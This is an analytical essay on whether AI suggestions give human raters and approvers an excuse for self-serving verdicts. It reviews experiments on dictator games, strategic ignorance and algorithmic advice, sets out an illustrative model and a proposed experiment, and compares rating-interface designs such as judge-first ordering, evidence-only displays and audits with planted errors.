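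These results are compatible with those of Klockmann and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Treiman compared people who were training an AI with people who weren't. Klockmann's dictators were all training an algorithm, but their share of the training data varied. Treiman's participants learned that an AI would be trained on their responses, and the instructions, as the researchers describe them, didn't mention any other contributors. People may behave better when they think an AI is learning from them in particular, and lose interest when they are one of many. If so, telling Treiman's participants that 99 other people were training the same AI should make them accept unfair offers more often.

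The games also involve different kinds of fairness. A dictator who wants to be fair has to give money to a stranger. A person who rejects a low offer is refusing to be treated badly, so they can act out of anger as well as principle, and they may find teaching an AI a lesson satisfying in itself. Treiman's result is therefore weaker evidence about raters who would have to give up something to benefit someone else.

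Paid raters have something in common with both Treiman's participants and Klockmann's dictators. They generally know that they are training an AI and that many other people are too. When they lose almost nothing by judging honestly, as with the two poems, they are probably more like Treiman's participants and may even take extra care. They are more like Klockmann's dictators when checking costs them real money.

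Nobody in either set of experiments saw a suggested answer, so suggestions didn't cause the extra selfishness in Klockmann's games. Raters on a large project may already feel so little responsibility for any one label that a suggestion would barely reduce their guilt. It might still help them justify the verdict itself, because they could cite the model's agreement, whereas the small effect of each label only excuses the consequences of a wrong verdict. A suggestion probably adds more cover when one person decides alone. Someone who approves an AI agent's command or signs off on a model's safety review can't spread the responsibility across 99 other people, but can still cite a machine's recommendation to go ahead.

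## How to tell an excuse from an honest error

An AI suggestion can change what a rater believes about an item, through anchoring or deference. It can also provide moral cover, which reduces the consequences of a mistake for the rater. Either effect can lead a rater to accept the same suggestion, so researchers need situations in which the two explanations predict different verdicts.

### Recommendations that change preferences

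*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models beliefs and costs separately. A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as a judge who can jail a defendant (safe) or release them (risky). Jailing someone who would have behaved well costs *c₁*, and releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime or miss court costs *c₂*. If the judge thinks the defendant will misbehave with probability *P*, jailing has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *c₁* and releasing has an expected cost of *P* × *c₂*. A judge who cares only about these costs therefore releases the defendant if *P* is no higher than *c₁* / (*c₁* + *c₂*).

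McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty, Δ, which the judge incurs only for a mistake made by going against the recommendation. If the algorithm recommends jail and the judge releases someone who reoffends, the judge's loss is *c₂* + Δ, so the threshold for release falls to *c₁* / (*c₁* + *c₂* + Δ). If *c₁* is 1, *c₂* is 3 and Δ is 2, the threshold falls from 25% to about 17%. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after taking the algorithm's recommendation into account would release the defendant without the personal penalty but jail them with it.

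The personal downside of departing from a recommendation might come from an institution. A doctor whose patient is harmed probably faces more scrutiny after departing from an algorithm's advice, and a hiring manager can explain a bad hire more easily if every assessment was favourable. The downside might also be psychological. People tend to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and they may count doing worse than the recommendation as a loss. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that institutions often punish only one kind of departure. Nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done, so a manager who ignores a recommendation to hire has little to fear.

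In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the judge interprets the algorithm's recommendation correctly but still follows it too often, and so underuses information the algorithm doesn't have. They prove that this can make a recommendation worse than none. Their remedy is for the algorithm to make the distorting recommendation less often, or to make none when its prediction is uncertain.

They also consider a flat penalty for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. This has much the same effect, except that a person may follow a recommendation they know to be wrong. That never happens when the penalty applies only to mistakes, because someone who is certain of the right answer doesn't expect to make one.

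The main model assumes that the designer and the decision-maker agree on how bad each mistake is, so it leaves out raters with a personal stake. McLaughlin and Spiess mention that if the two disagree, a recommendation that people are reluctant to defy might improve decisions by pulling them toward what the designer wants. A suggestion that goes against a rater's interest might have this effect.

### A rater with something to gain

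A small model can include the rater's stake. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from the published literature. The rater chooses between two verdicts, and only verdict S pays.

- *b* is what the rater gains by choosing S.
- *p* is the probability, in the rater's own opinion, that S is wrong.
- *c* is the moral cost of giving a wrong verdict, meaning the guilt or blame the rater expects.
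- *e* is the share of that cost that disappears if the rater followed a suggestion of S.
- *k* is the effort of departing from the suggestion.

If the rater chooses S, they gain *b* and expect a moral cost of *pc*(1 − *e*). If they choose the other verdict, they spend *k* on effort, and that verdict is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so they expect a moral cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. The rater therefore picks S when

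*b* − *pc*(1 − *e*) > −*k* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Moving every term that contains *p* to the right gives

*b* + *k* + *c* > *pc* + *pc*(1 − *e*) = *pc*(2 − *e*)

and dividing by *c*(2 − *e*) gives the threshold:

*p* < (*b* + *k* + *c*) / (*c*(2 − *e*))

Without a suggestion, *k* and *e* are both zero. Let *c* be 10, and suppose the raters' doubts about S are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the threshold equals the share of items on which they choose S.

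| What the suggestion of S does | S chosen, no stake | S chosen, stake (*b* = 2) | Effect of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no suggestion | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Only makes departing an effort (*k* = 2, *e* = 0) | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Only gives cover (*k* = 0, *e* = 0.5) | 67% | 80% | 13 points |

Effort makes raters choose S more often, but by the same amount with and without a stake. Moral cover also increases the effect of the stake. Guilt discourages raters from taking the money, so when a suggestion removes some of that guilt, the same money changes more verdicts. In this model, the sign of a self-serving excuse is that the stake has a larger effect with a suggestion than without one.

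McLaughlin and Spiess's personal cost, an extra penalty for mistakes made against the suggestion, has the opposite effect. Suppose that this penalty is 10 and that following the suggestion brings no relief. The threshold becomes (*b* + *c* + Δ) / (2*c* + Δ), and raters choose S on 67% of items without a stake and 73% with one. Without a stake, comfort from following a suggestion and fear of departing from it produce the same 67%. But comfort raises the stake's effect from 10 percentage points to 13, while fear reduces it to 7. An experiment without a stake therefore can't tell comfort from fear, and an experiment with one might find that a suggestion makes raters less responsive to money.

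### Following a suggestion to stay safe

In the model, cover raises acceptance of S from 50% to 67% even when the rater gains nothing from S. A rater who thinks S is 60% likely to be wrong still chooses it, because a mistake shared with the AI is half as bad for the rater as one made alone. This is defensive deference, in which the rater prefers the error that is easier to defend but neither trusts the suggestion nor has anchored on it.

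Beck and colleagues found that people accept wrong suggestions when no verdict pays a bonus, and Krügel and colleagues found that advice changes opinions about a dilemma in which the participants had nothing at stake. These results show that suggestions can influence people who have nothing to gain, but not that they do so by changing beliefs. Some participants may have thought the suggestion was probably wrong and followed it to be safe, which makes the results weaker evidence against moral cover.

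People do trade one error for another to avoid trouble. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied tennis officials, who had no obvious financial interest in whether a ball was in or out. From 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. Overturning an "in" call during a rally settled the point. But an "out" call stopped play, so if Hawk-Eye overturned it, the umpire had to decide whether to replay the point or award it. Players could dispute that decision too.

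Once players could challenge calls, officials made fewer of the mistakes that lead to arguments. Among balls that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, the share of "in" balls wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points, while the share of "out" balls wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 points. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the data include only 109 matches from before challenges and 589 from after. But officials also called "in" more often within a match after Hawk-Eye had overturned an "out" call, which supports the explanation. These officials made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's verdict, so this is evidence of defensive judgment rather than deference to a suggestion.

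### How many judgments it would take

The difference between 13 points and 10 is small, and it is a difference between two differences, which makes it hard to measure. Each of the four percentages involved has its own sampling error, and the errors add up. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.3 points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed in each of the four groups is about

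(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.87 / 0.033² ≈ 6,200

where 0.87 is the sum of share × (1 − share) over the groups. That makes nearly 25,000 judgments in total.

The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent. But some raters are more lenient than others, so ten verdicts from one person carry less information than ten from different people. If each rater judges ten items, with a fairly modest correlation of 0.1 between one rater's verdicts, the study would need about 11,700 judgments per group, or some 4,700 raters altogether. Beck and colleagues' 2,784 participants, who judged ten tables each, would not be enough.

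Raising the stake *b* from 2 to 4 doubles the difference to 6.7 points, so the study needs only about 1,300 independent judgments per group. But if the stake or the excuse is too strong, an experiment could miss moral cover. For example, if a suggestion removed 90% of the moral cost, raters would choose S on 91% of items without a stake and 100% with one. The stake would then add only 9 points, fewer than without a suggestion, because raters would already choose S on most items even without a stake.

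### When honest raters look self-serving

The sign can also appear when there is no cover. The table assumes that raters' doubts are spread evenly and that the suggestion doesn't change them. Suppose instead that S looks doubtful on every item, with *p* spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. Without a suggestion, no rater would choose S, even with a stake. Now suppose an AI suggests S, and that it is right 70% of the time whatever the true answer. Raters who update their beliefs correctly would choose S on 25% of the items without a stake and 44% with one. The effect of the stake rises from zero to 19 points, even though the suggestion gave no cover.

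The suggestion has made many honest raters undecided, so a small bonus is enough to sway them. Extra effort can do the same. On the same doubtful items, a suggestion that gives no information but takes 2 units of effort to overrule would raise the effect of the stake from zero to 25 points. To interpret a result, researchers therefore have to know how doubtful the items were, keep the effort equal, and find out how the suggestion changed raters' beliefs.

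Signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, can partly distinguish an excuse from an honest error. It separates *sensitivity*, how well a rater tells right answers from wrong ones, from the *criterion*, how readily the rater marks answers "correct". Let *H* be the share of right answers that the rater marks "correct", and *F* the share of wrong answers that the rater marks "correct". *Z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity is *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and the criterion is −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], so a negative criterion means the rater leans toward "correct".

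| Rater | Right answers marked "correct" | Wrong answers marked "correct" | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Leaning toward "correct" | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Less attentive | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

The leaning rater in this invented example distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as the careful rater does, but accepts doubtful answers more readily. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment that used these measures to study AI assistance. Its 290 participants judged whether a text contained a theme, using one of five interfaces that ranged from no AI to a recommendation with explanations. The researchers varied only the interface, so the experiment can't show how having a stake changes a rater's criterion.

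Measuring raters' criterion and sensitivity separates bias toward an answer from inattention better than it separates motives. A rater who knowingly uses the suggestion as an excuse should show a changed criterion but the same sensitivity, while a careless reader should show reduced sensitivity. But anchoring and deference also change the criterion, and a rater who avoids looking closely because the suggestion is convenient will also lose sensitivity.

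### An experiment that could decide the matter

The experiment needs a task in which researchers know how doubtful each item should look. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) used a suitable one. Participants made 25 hiring decisions in which they knew each applicant's role and the algorithm had access to the applicant's personality type. They could consult a chart at any time to see how role and personality type related to ability. In such a task, researchers can calculate what an honest and careful person should decide, with or without a recommendation.

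A wrong verdict would also have to hurt somebody, such as by taking money from a charity, because a rater who feels no guilt doesn't need an excuse. The stake should be a cash bonus for one verdict, and researchers should choose at random which verdict pays. Saved time would be a poor stake, even though *When Thinking Pays Off*, by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, identifies people's usual incentives when working with AI as one cause of over-reliance. Saved effort and money add together in the model (*b* + *k*), so an experiment with saved time as the stake couldn't separate their effects. Both verdicts should therefore take one click.

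Researchers would then vary four things: whether the rater has a stake, whether the AI suggests the verdict that pays or the other one, whether the suggestion carries information or is openly random, and whether the rater learns about the stake before or after judging the item. Some raters would see no suggestion. The three explanations predict different results.

| Condition | Suggestions excuse | Suggestions mislead | Suggestions relieve people of hard choices |
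|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion, no stake | Perhaps more acceptance, to avoid blame | More acceptance | More acceptance, mainly on hard items |
| Suggestion of the verdict that pays | The stake matters more than without a suggestion | The stake matters no more, after allowing for changed beliefs | The stake matters no more |
| Suggestion of the other verdict | A weaker pull than a suggestion of the verdict that pays | An equal pull | An equal pull |
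| Openly random suggestion | A pull mainly toward the verdict that pays | An equal pull both ways from anchoring, none from deference | An equal pull both ways, mainly on hard items |
| Stake revealed after judging | A smaller effect of the stake, if the excuse works by changing beliefs | No change | No change |

The random suggestion is the most useful condition because it gives raters no good reason to change their minds. In the illustrative model, with *e* at 0.5 and a stake of 2, randomly suggesting S raises the share of raters choosing it by 20 points, from 60% to 80%. If suggesting the other verdict gives that verdict the same cover, the share choosing S falls by 13 points, to 47%. Without a stake, either suggestion shifts the share by 17 points toward the suggested verdict. If the suggestion only adds effort, the shift is 10 points in each direction, with or without a stake.

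Even if raters ignored random suggestions, they might still use informative ones as excuses. "The AI said it was correct" may ease a rater's conscience only if the AI's suggestions are reliable, and random ones are not. A test would therefore still need informative suggestions, and it would have to account carefully for what raters learn from them.

Revealing the stake late, as in the experiments on advisers' bonuses, would help distinguish raters who persuade themselves that the suggestion is right from raters who knowingly use it as an excuse. Researchers would also need to vary the timing for raters who see no suggestion, because learning about the money early can distract a rater from the item.

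Two extra measurements would make the results easier to read. Researchers could pay raters for accurate estimates of how likely S is to be wrong. Raters who have anchored on the suggestion will report less doubt, while raters who only feel excused may say that S is probably wrong and choose it anyway. (Raters who have talked themselves into a convenient belief will look like the ones who anchored, unless the stake changes their estimates.)

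Researchers could also ask for a first verdict before showing the suggestion. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order in an image-labelling task, with an AI that was right 85% of the time, to separate raters who changed their answer from those who had already agreed with the AI. But a first verdict may take away the excuse, because a rater who has just entered "wrong" will find it harder to believe that the answer looked correct all along.

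### What existing studies have covered

Researchers have already run several of these conditions, but in different experiments and mostly with different tasks. The studies by Beck and Krügel included AI suggestions but offered no bonus for reaching a particular verdict. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's adviser experiments varied when people learned about their commission, but had no AI suggestions. The die-roll experiment with GPT-J had a stake and advice both for and against lying, but every participant stood to gain from lying. Leib and colleagues later compared selfish and prosocial advice, but measured only how onlookers punished the choices.

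In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dictator games, investments and forecasts. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an AI chatbot first. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. This reduction did not differ significantly between moral tasks and others.

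Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that people mainly used the chatbot for information and allowed for its flattery. This is some evidence against moral cover, since people who were leaning toward a selfish choice got plenty of arguments for it but moved no further toward it than everyone else did. However, the researchers measured the gap between selfish and generous people, which would have stayed the same if the chatbot had made both groups more selfish by the same amount.

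*Beyond social influence* (Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald, 2024) reports the closest test of random suggestions. In its first two studies, with 1,280 participants in total, some participants received recommendations from a computer and learned that it was equally likely to recommend either option. In dictator games, participants chose between two options, such as 70 points for themselves and 10 for a recipient, or 50 points each. In other tasks, they divided points between two strangers and had nothing to gain. A third study, with 481 participants, used similar tasks.

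| Random recommendation | Own payoff at stake, Studies 1 and 2 | Own payoff at stake, Study 3 | Only strangers' payoffs, Studies 1 and 2 | Only strangers' payoffs, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairer option | More fair choices | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Less fair option | No clear effect | Fewer fair choices | No clear effect | Fewer fair choices |

Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues reasoned that if people use recommendations to shed responsibility, they should follow selfish recommendations but not fair ones, and only when their own money is at stake. In the dictator games of the first two studies, participants did the reverse, following random recommendations to be fair and ignoring random recommendations to be selfish. In the third study, they followed only the selfish ones, as predicted. The timing of the recommendation doesn't seem to explain the conflict,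 because it made no difference that participants in the first study, but not the second, chose once before seeing it.

The third study also supports the excuse view less than its dictator games suggest. Participants followed the less fair recommendation at least as strongly when dividing points between strangers, where they had no selfish choice to excuse. Anchoring could explain that. But another comparison gives some support to the excuse view. For some participants, the computer highlighted an option at random without calling it a recommendation. Highlighting the less fair option changed how people divided points between strangers, but it had no clear effect in the dictator games, where only a recommendation made people more selfish. People may need something that counts as advice before they can use it to justify taking more for themselves.

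Recipients seem to have accepted the excuse. They rated the selfish option as more appropriate when the computer had recommended it.

The studies may conflict only by chance. In the third study, about 50 people received a random recommendation to be selfish, and together they made roughly 200 choices in dictator games. By the calculation above, a study would need thousands of choices in each group to show that a suggestion had made self-interest a few points stronger.

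## Interface designs that create or remove cover

Developers have to decide whether a label field starts blank, whether sources are expanded or collapsed, and who checks the result. Each choice could make it easier or harder for raters to use a suggestion as an excuse. Most of the evidence comes from sharing games, where people had a stake but no AI suggestion, or from rating tasks, where raters saw suggestions but earned no bonus for a particular verdict.

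### What raters see without clicking

In the original hidden-payoff game, ignorance was the default, so a dictator who did nothing never learned the recipient's payoffs. Grossman (2014) varied the default in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*. The share of dictators who stayed ignorant was 45% when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to avoid learning them.

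Laziness can't explain why a quarter chose ignorance in the middle version, because looking and not looking took the same effort. The fall from 25% to 3% is harder to interpret. Some people may have accepted the default, which in the last version was to see the facts. Grossman and Hua think that having to choose ignorance weakens it as an excuse, but they also say that effort or attention could explain these effects. The 25% figure also isn't a reliable guide to other settings. When Larson and Capra made both choices equally easy, more than half of their much smaller group avoided the information.

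A fact-checking tool could similarly open its sources automatically and make raters click to close them. This is easy to build, but a source may run to several pages and a rater can scroll past it, whereas a dictator had only a few numbers to read. If the software logs which sources it displayed, it may even look as if the rater checked a source they never read.

The label field can also start out blank or filled with the AI's suggestion. In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowds adopted most of GPT-4's themes whether the form had already highlighted them or only listed them, so leaving the field blank may achieve little if the suggestion is still beside it.

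Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis of wilful ignorance, suggests making the ethical option the default. For a rater, that could mean an "unverified" label that stays until the rater opens a source. Vu also suspects that a strong moral emphasis makes people feel threatened and more inclined to avoid information. This second idea still needs testing, but it's a reason to be careful with banners that remind raters of their duty.

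### One screen or two

The layout of a choice may matter even when the default stays the same. Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Unwillingly Informed*, gave some dictators a single screen where they could choose option A, choose option B or ask to see the recipient's payoffs. Others decided on one screen whether to see the payoffs, and chose between A and B on the next. According to the trial's registry entry, *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders* (2022), separate screens cut the share of dictators who chose not to see the payoffs by more than half.

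On a single screen, a person can go straight to the profitable option without considering whether to look. With separate screens, people have to say whether they want to look, so declining feels more like a decision.

Other results make the finding less certain. Grossman had tried both layouts in the earlier work on defaults, and Grossman and Hua report that ignorance rates were nearly identical between them, although the two versions also differed in other ways. According to the registry entry, the later team's first attempt to reproduce the basic effect of hidden information, with 116 pairs, failed. Their second attempt succeeded, and they then ran the main study.

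A rating form could first ask whether the rater wants to open the source, then ask for the verdict on a second page. This adds a page to every item. The dictators in these games faced the question once, but a rater might face it hundreds of times a week and start clicking through without thinking. Separate screens also don't reduce anchoring if the suggested answer is still in view.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

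Raters can't anchor on a suggestion or use it as an excuse if they haven't seen it. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Duolingo project in which annotators working in 11 languages labelled short texts by what they revealed about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. The annotators made their own judgments before considering any model output. The researchers chose this order because of earlier evidence, including the tagging experiment, that suggestions can shift labels.

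*WhoSaidIt* illustrates the design but doesn't test it, because the researchers didn't compare it with the opposite order. GPT-4o also had some influence before labelling began, because language experts reviewed its observations about patterns in earlier labels and used them to write the annotators' guidelines.

By contrast, the *Divide, Cache, Conquer* project went back to correcting the model's labels for the next 160 text fragments, because labelling without the model's answers took its two annotators about 50% longer and slightly lowered agreement. The time saved is a good reason, but the higher agreement is a weaker one, because annotators who lean on the same suggestions will agree more with the model and with each other, whether or not the labels are right.

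At that rate, a job that takes 100 hours with suggestions would take 150 without them. If the interface hid suggestions on a random tenth of the items, the job would take 105 hours, and the developer could still measure how much the suggestions shifted verdicts.

Another compromise is to record a first verdict, then show the suggestion and let the rater revise. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance (trusting an AI when it is wrong). But the rater may still use the AI as an excuse at the revision stage, by switching from "wrong" to "correct" and crediting the suggestion. Switching may also feel safer, because keeping a verdict that conflicts with the suggestion leaves a record of having ignored it. Developers can avoid both problems by making the first verdict final, but then the rater can't use anything learned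 from the model to improve it.

The interface should show raters the sources before they give a first verdict. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) found that many people will look at how a choice affects others after making it, but not before. If raters can open a source only after submitting a final verdict, reading it may satisfy their curiosity without improving the label.

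Developers could also wait until raters have judged an item to tell them which verdict earns a bonus, since advisers who learned about their commission late gave less biased advice. This works only for bonuses, because raters know from the start when they can save time by skipping a check.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

A tool can also help raters without telling them what to conclude. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences where their fact-checking AI was least confident. Some raters saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

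Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also misled raters. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect, but the result was close to the significance threshold, so it may not differ much from the others. These findings fit the warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* about persuasive explanations.

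By a later round, raters from the same pool had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence items, and showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Models have improved since these tests, so the accuracy figures are out of date. A better model would mislead raters less often, but they might also check it less.

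These raters earned nothing extra for a particular verdict, so the experiment tests over-reliance on the AI rather than its use as an excuse. Showing raters evidence without an AI verdict probably gives them less cover, because they can't claim to have followed the AI's judgment. But a rater who wants to mark an answer "correct" can still pick out the one quotation that supports it.

Replacing a recommendation with a prediction might also remove some cover, since Kentucky judges changed their decisions when a new law added recommendations to the risk levels they already had. The distinction hardly matters for factual labels, because predicting that a sentence is accurate amounts to recommending "accurate". It matters more when someone has to approve an AI agent's action. The prediction "this command will delete 40 files that have no backup" leaves the person to decide whether that is acceptable,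 while a preselected approve button makes the choice for them.

Another design shows raters arguments for both verdicts. Jain and colleagues tested a version in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. Raters did no better or worse than those without help, whichever verdict the AI had originally reached. They were significantly less accurate than raters who saw only the quotations, and may have ignored the arguments. This design always gives a rater with a stake an argument for the verdict that benefits them. It also gives them the opposing argument, so they can't claim that nobody raised the problem.

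A developer could instead have the model suggest whichever verdict goes against the rater's interest. Raters who ignored it might feel more to blame, and onlookers punished selfish people more when those people had ignored advice to be generous. But in the experiments by Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues, people responded inconsistently to recommendations to be fair. The developer would also have to know what each rater stands to gain, and would mislead honest raters whenever the suggested verdict was wrong. The developer could more honestly flag doubtful items as "check this one" without suggesting an answer.

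Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the items between AI and people. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where it was confident and used a majority vote of unaided raters on the other 280. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also had the quotations. Raters don't need to see the AI's verdict in this arrangement, so they can't use it as an excuse. But nobody checks the sentences on which the AI is confident, and by the study's figures it was wrong on about 125 of them.

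### Several suggestions, or a button to ask again

If raters can ask the model again, they can keep asking until it gives the answer they want. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, its answers are independent, and a rater wants it to support a wrong label. A single answer will support that label 20% of the time, but at least one of five answers will support it 67% of the time. Repeated answers from one model are usually more alike than independent answers would be, so the real risk should be smaller.

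Chen and Heese (2020), in *Fishing for Good News*, tested whether self-interest affects how people gather information. Dictators chose between two options without knowing which one would reduce another person's payment. They could look at as many free pieces of evidence as they liked, and after each piece the researchers told them the updated probability that each option was the harmful one. For some dictators, one option also paid them more. Those dictators were more likely to keep looking when the evidence so far mostly suggested that this option was harmful, and to stop when it mostly suggested that it was harmless. The tendency was stronger among more intelligent people, so confusion probably isn't the cause.

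The researchers' model explains why. In one version, choosing an option causes guilt of θ(1 − *q*)², where *q* is the probability that the option is harmless and θ is the guilt of certainly harming someone. One option also pays *r*. If *r* is zero, a dictator who starts with even odds keeps looking until almost certain which option is harmless. If *r* is positive but less than θ, the dictator takes the paid option once the probability that it is harmless reaches √(1 − *r*/θ), which is 80% when *r* is 36% of θ. The dictator gives up the paid option only when almost certain that it does harm.

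This lopsided search can still reduce harm. In the same example, a dictator with no information would take the paid option and harm the other person half the time, while one who searched this way would do so only 12.5% of the time. In the experiment, Chen and Heese found that searching this way may even cause less harm than having no stake, because the stake can lead people to gather more information overall.

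A button that regenerates a suggestion is probably worse, because the new answer may replace the one before it, whereas the dictators always saw a probability that included the bad news. A form could instead show a running tally, such as "correct" in two of seven attempts. Raters then couldn't use the AI's agreement as an excuse, unless the tally happened to favor the judgment they wanted. But a tally also combines a verdict with a confidence score, which was one of the combinations that misled raters in the fact-checking study.

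Letting raters choose their own AI assistant creates a similar problem. In *Shooting the Messenger?* (Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues, 2019), students chose between €9 and €15 for themselves, knowing that one of the options would cancel a €15 donation to charity. An adviser, who usually knew which one, could tell them or send a picture of a cute animal instead. In one version, students could see what each adviser had sent them before and choose whom to consult. About a quarter avoided advisers who consistently informed them. In another version, the researchers assigned advisers at random, and students who could no longer avoid the information behaved more generously.

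People may choose a biased source for reasons other than moral cover. In *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, Innocenti and Rohde (2025) asked a large sample of Germans how much to give to a shared fund whose return was uncertain. Before deciding, some participants could consult one of two sources, one that tended to report a low return and one that tended to report a high return. Most chose the source that tended to report a low return, and those offered the sources gave less on average than those who were not.

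Selfish participants were more likely than others to choose the source that leaned toward a high return, which suggests that they were not mainly looking for excuses. Only that source could sometimes prove that the return was low, and Innocenti and Rohde think people mostly wanted proof that their preferred contribution was right. Using the other source as an excuse seems to have been less common. Contributions still fell, so offering raters both a strict and a lenient assistant could distort their verdicts even if few raters are looking for an excuse.

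One experiment suggests that people don't simply choose AI advisers that agree with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas and three advisers built around each person's answers to a questionnaire about values. When asked which they would consult, participants most often (40% of the time) chose an adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured.

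However, the researchers inferred that favoured decision from the questionnaire, and it may not have been what the participant wanted to do. In one example, the adviser tells a person who values family to take a promotion because the extra money is a way of caring for the children. That advice would give someone who already wanted the promotion a very good excuse to take it. Participants also had no money at stake, so the study provides little evidence about whether raters would look for verdicts that suit them.

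### Names, reasons and audits

Putting a rater's name on each verdict should discourage excuses if raters care what other people think. The evidence is mixed. The AlphaGalileo press release *Guilt makes us more prosocial* describes an experiment in which nearly 8,000 people in 20 countries divided money with strangers. Some could avoid learning how their choice affected the other person, and some knew their decision would be public. Guilt was the strongest motive for generosity in every country. Grossman and Hua note that the threat of public shaming had no effect.

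Attaching raters' names to their verdicts could also encourage them to agree with the model, because a mistake shared with the AI is easier to defend than one made alone. It may therefore matter whether the record shows the suggestion as well as the verdict. Shalvi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people hurt by a selfish choice punished the chooser less if the chooser had been advised to be selfish. Leib and colleagues found a similar effect among onlookers. Leaving the suggestion out of the record would remove that protection, but it would also make raters take all the blame for errors that the interface encouraged.

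Requiring written reasons makes a rater find something to say about the item itself. The interface might usefully ask for the best argument against the chosen verdict. When Babcock and Loewenstein asked negotiators to list the weaknesses in their own case, the two sides' guesses about the judge's award moved much closer together. But those negotiators did the exercise once, before a single negotiation. A rater who has to write a sentence for every item may soon start pasting in the same one or asking a chatbot to write it.

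If only raters who reject a suggestion must explain themselves, as Kentucky's judges had to when they overruled a recommendation, accepting it becomes easier and safer. A form could keep the two choices equal by asking for reasons on a random sample of items, whether or not the rater accepted the suggestion.

Audits are more promising because they can reward correct verdicts instead of agreement. One method mixes in items with known answers, including some on which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong. If a rater saves about 33 cents' worth of time by accepting a suggestion without reading the item, and 2% of suggestions are deliberate errors, the rater loses money overall only if the penalty for accepting each error is more than about $17. If 10% are deliberate errors, a penalty of about $3.50 is enough. But careful raters will miss some errors too, and a heavy penalty could drive them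 away or make them reject good suggestions. Preparing reliable answers also takes experts' time.

The effect depends on where the known answers come from. If developers take them from a model, raters can protect themselves by predicting what the model would say. The same thing can happen if auditors mainly review labels that differ from the model's. If they review half of the disagreements but only 5% of the agreements, a wrong label that matches the model's is one-tenth as likely to be reviewed as one that doesn't.

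Gao and colleagues used both kinds of audit. A senior expert checked randomly chosen labels and also reviewed selected cases where the model disagreed with the annotator. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it. That rule gives some protection to an annotator who disagrees with the model. The researchers didn't test whether the audits changed how annotators worked.

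An audit may work better if it reaches people while they can still change their answer. Grossman and colleagues let a third person show dictators the payoffs they had chosen not to see. The third person did this for almost half of the dictators, most of whom then changed their choice to benefit the recipient, even when it cost them money. Knowing that someone might inform them did not make dictators more likely to look for themselves, although an earlier experiment by Lind and colleagues, which Shalvi and colleagues describe, found that it did. Showing raters the missing source before accepting their verdict could therefore be more effective than warning them that somebody may check later.

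When dictators could reward the person who had informed them, most did, but those who had received bad news were more likely to refuse. Raters may likewise resent auditors who give them bad news, so developers should be cautious about letting raters' opinions affect an auditor's pay.

### Changing what a verdict costs or pays

Making it equally easy to accept or reject a suggestion removes one reason to prefer the AI's answer, though it doesn't reduce anchoring. The experiment by Beck and colleagues supports this, because people rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection required typing. The quick solution is one click for either verdict. Requiring the same typing for both would also equalize the effort, but it would lose much of the time that suggestions were supposed to save.

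Changing how raters earn their pay addresses their motive for self-serving judgments. *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2013) found that people in a sharing game avoided information more, and behaved more selfishly, when the fair option cost them more money. How much the other person stood to gain had little effect. If raters earned the same whichever verdict they gave, they might therefore have less reason to favor one verdict and less reason to avoid finding out whether it is wrong. By the same reasoning, telling raters how much harm a bad label can do may not change much.

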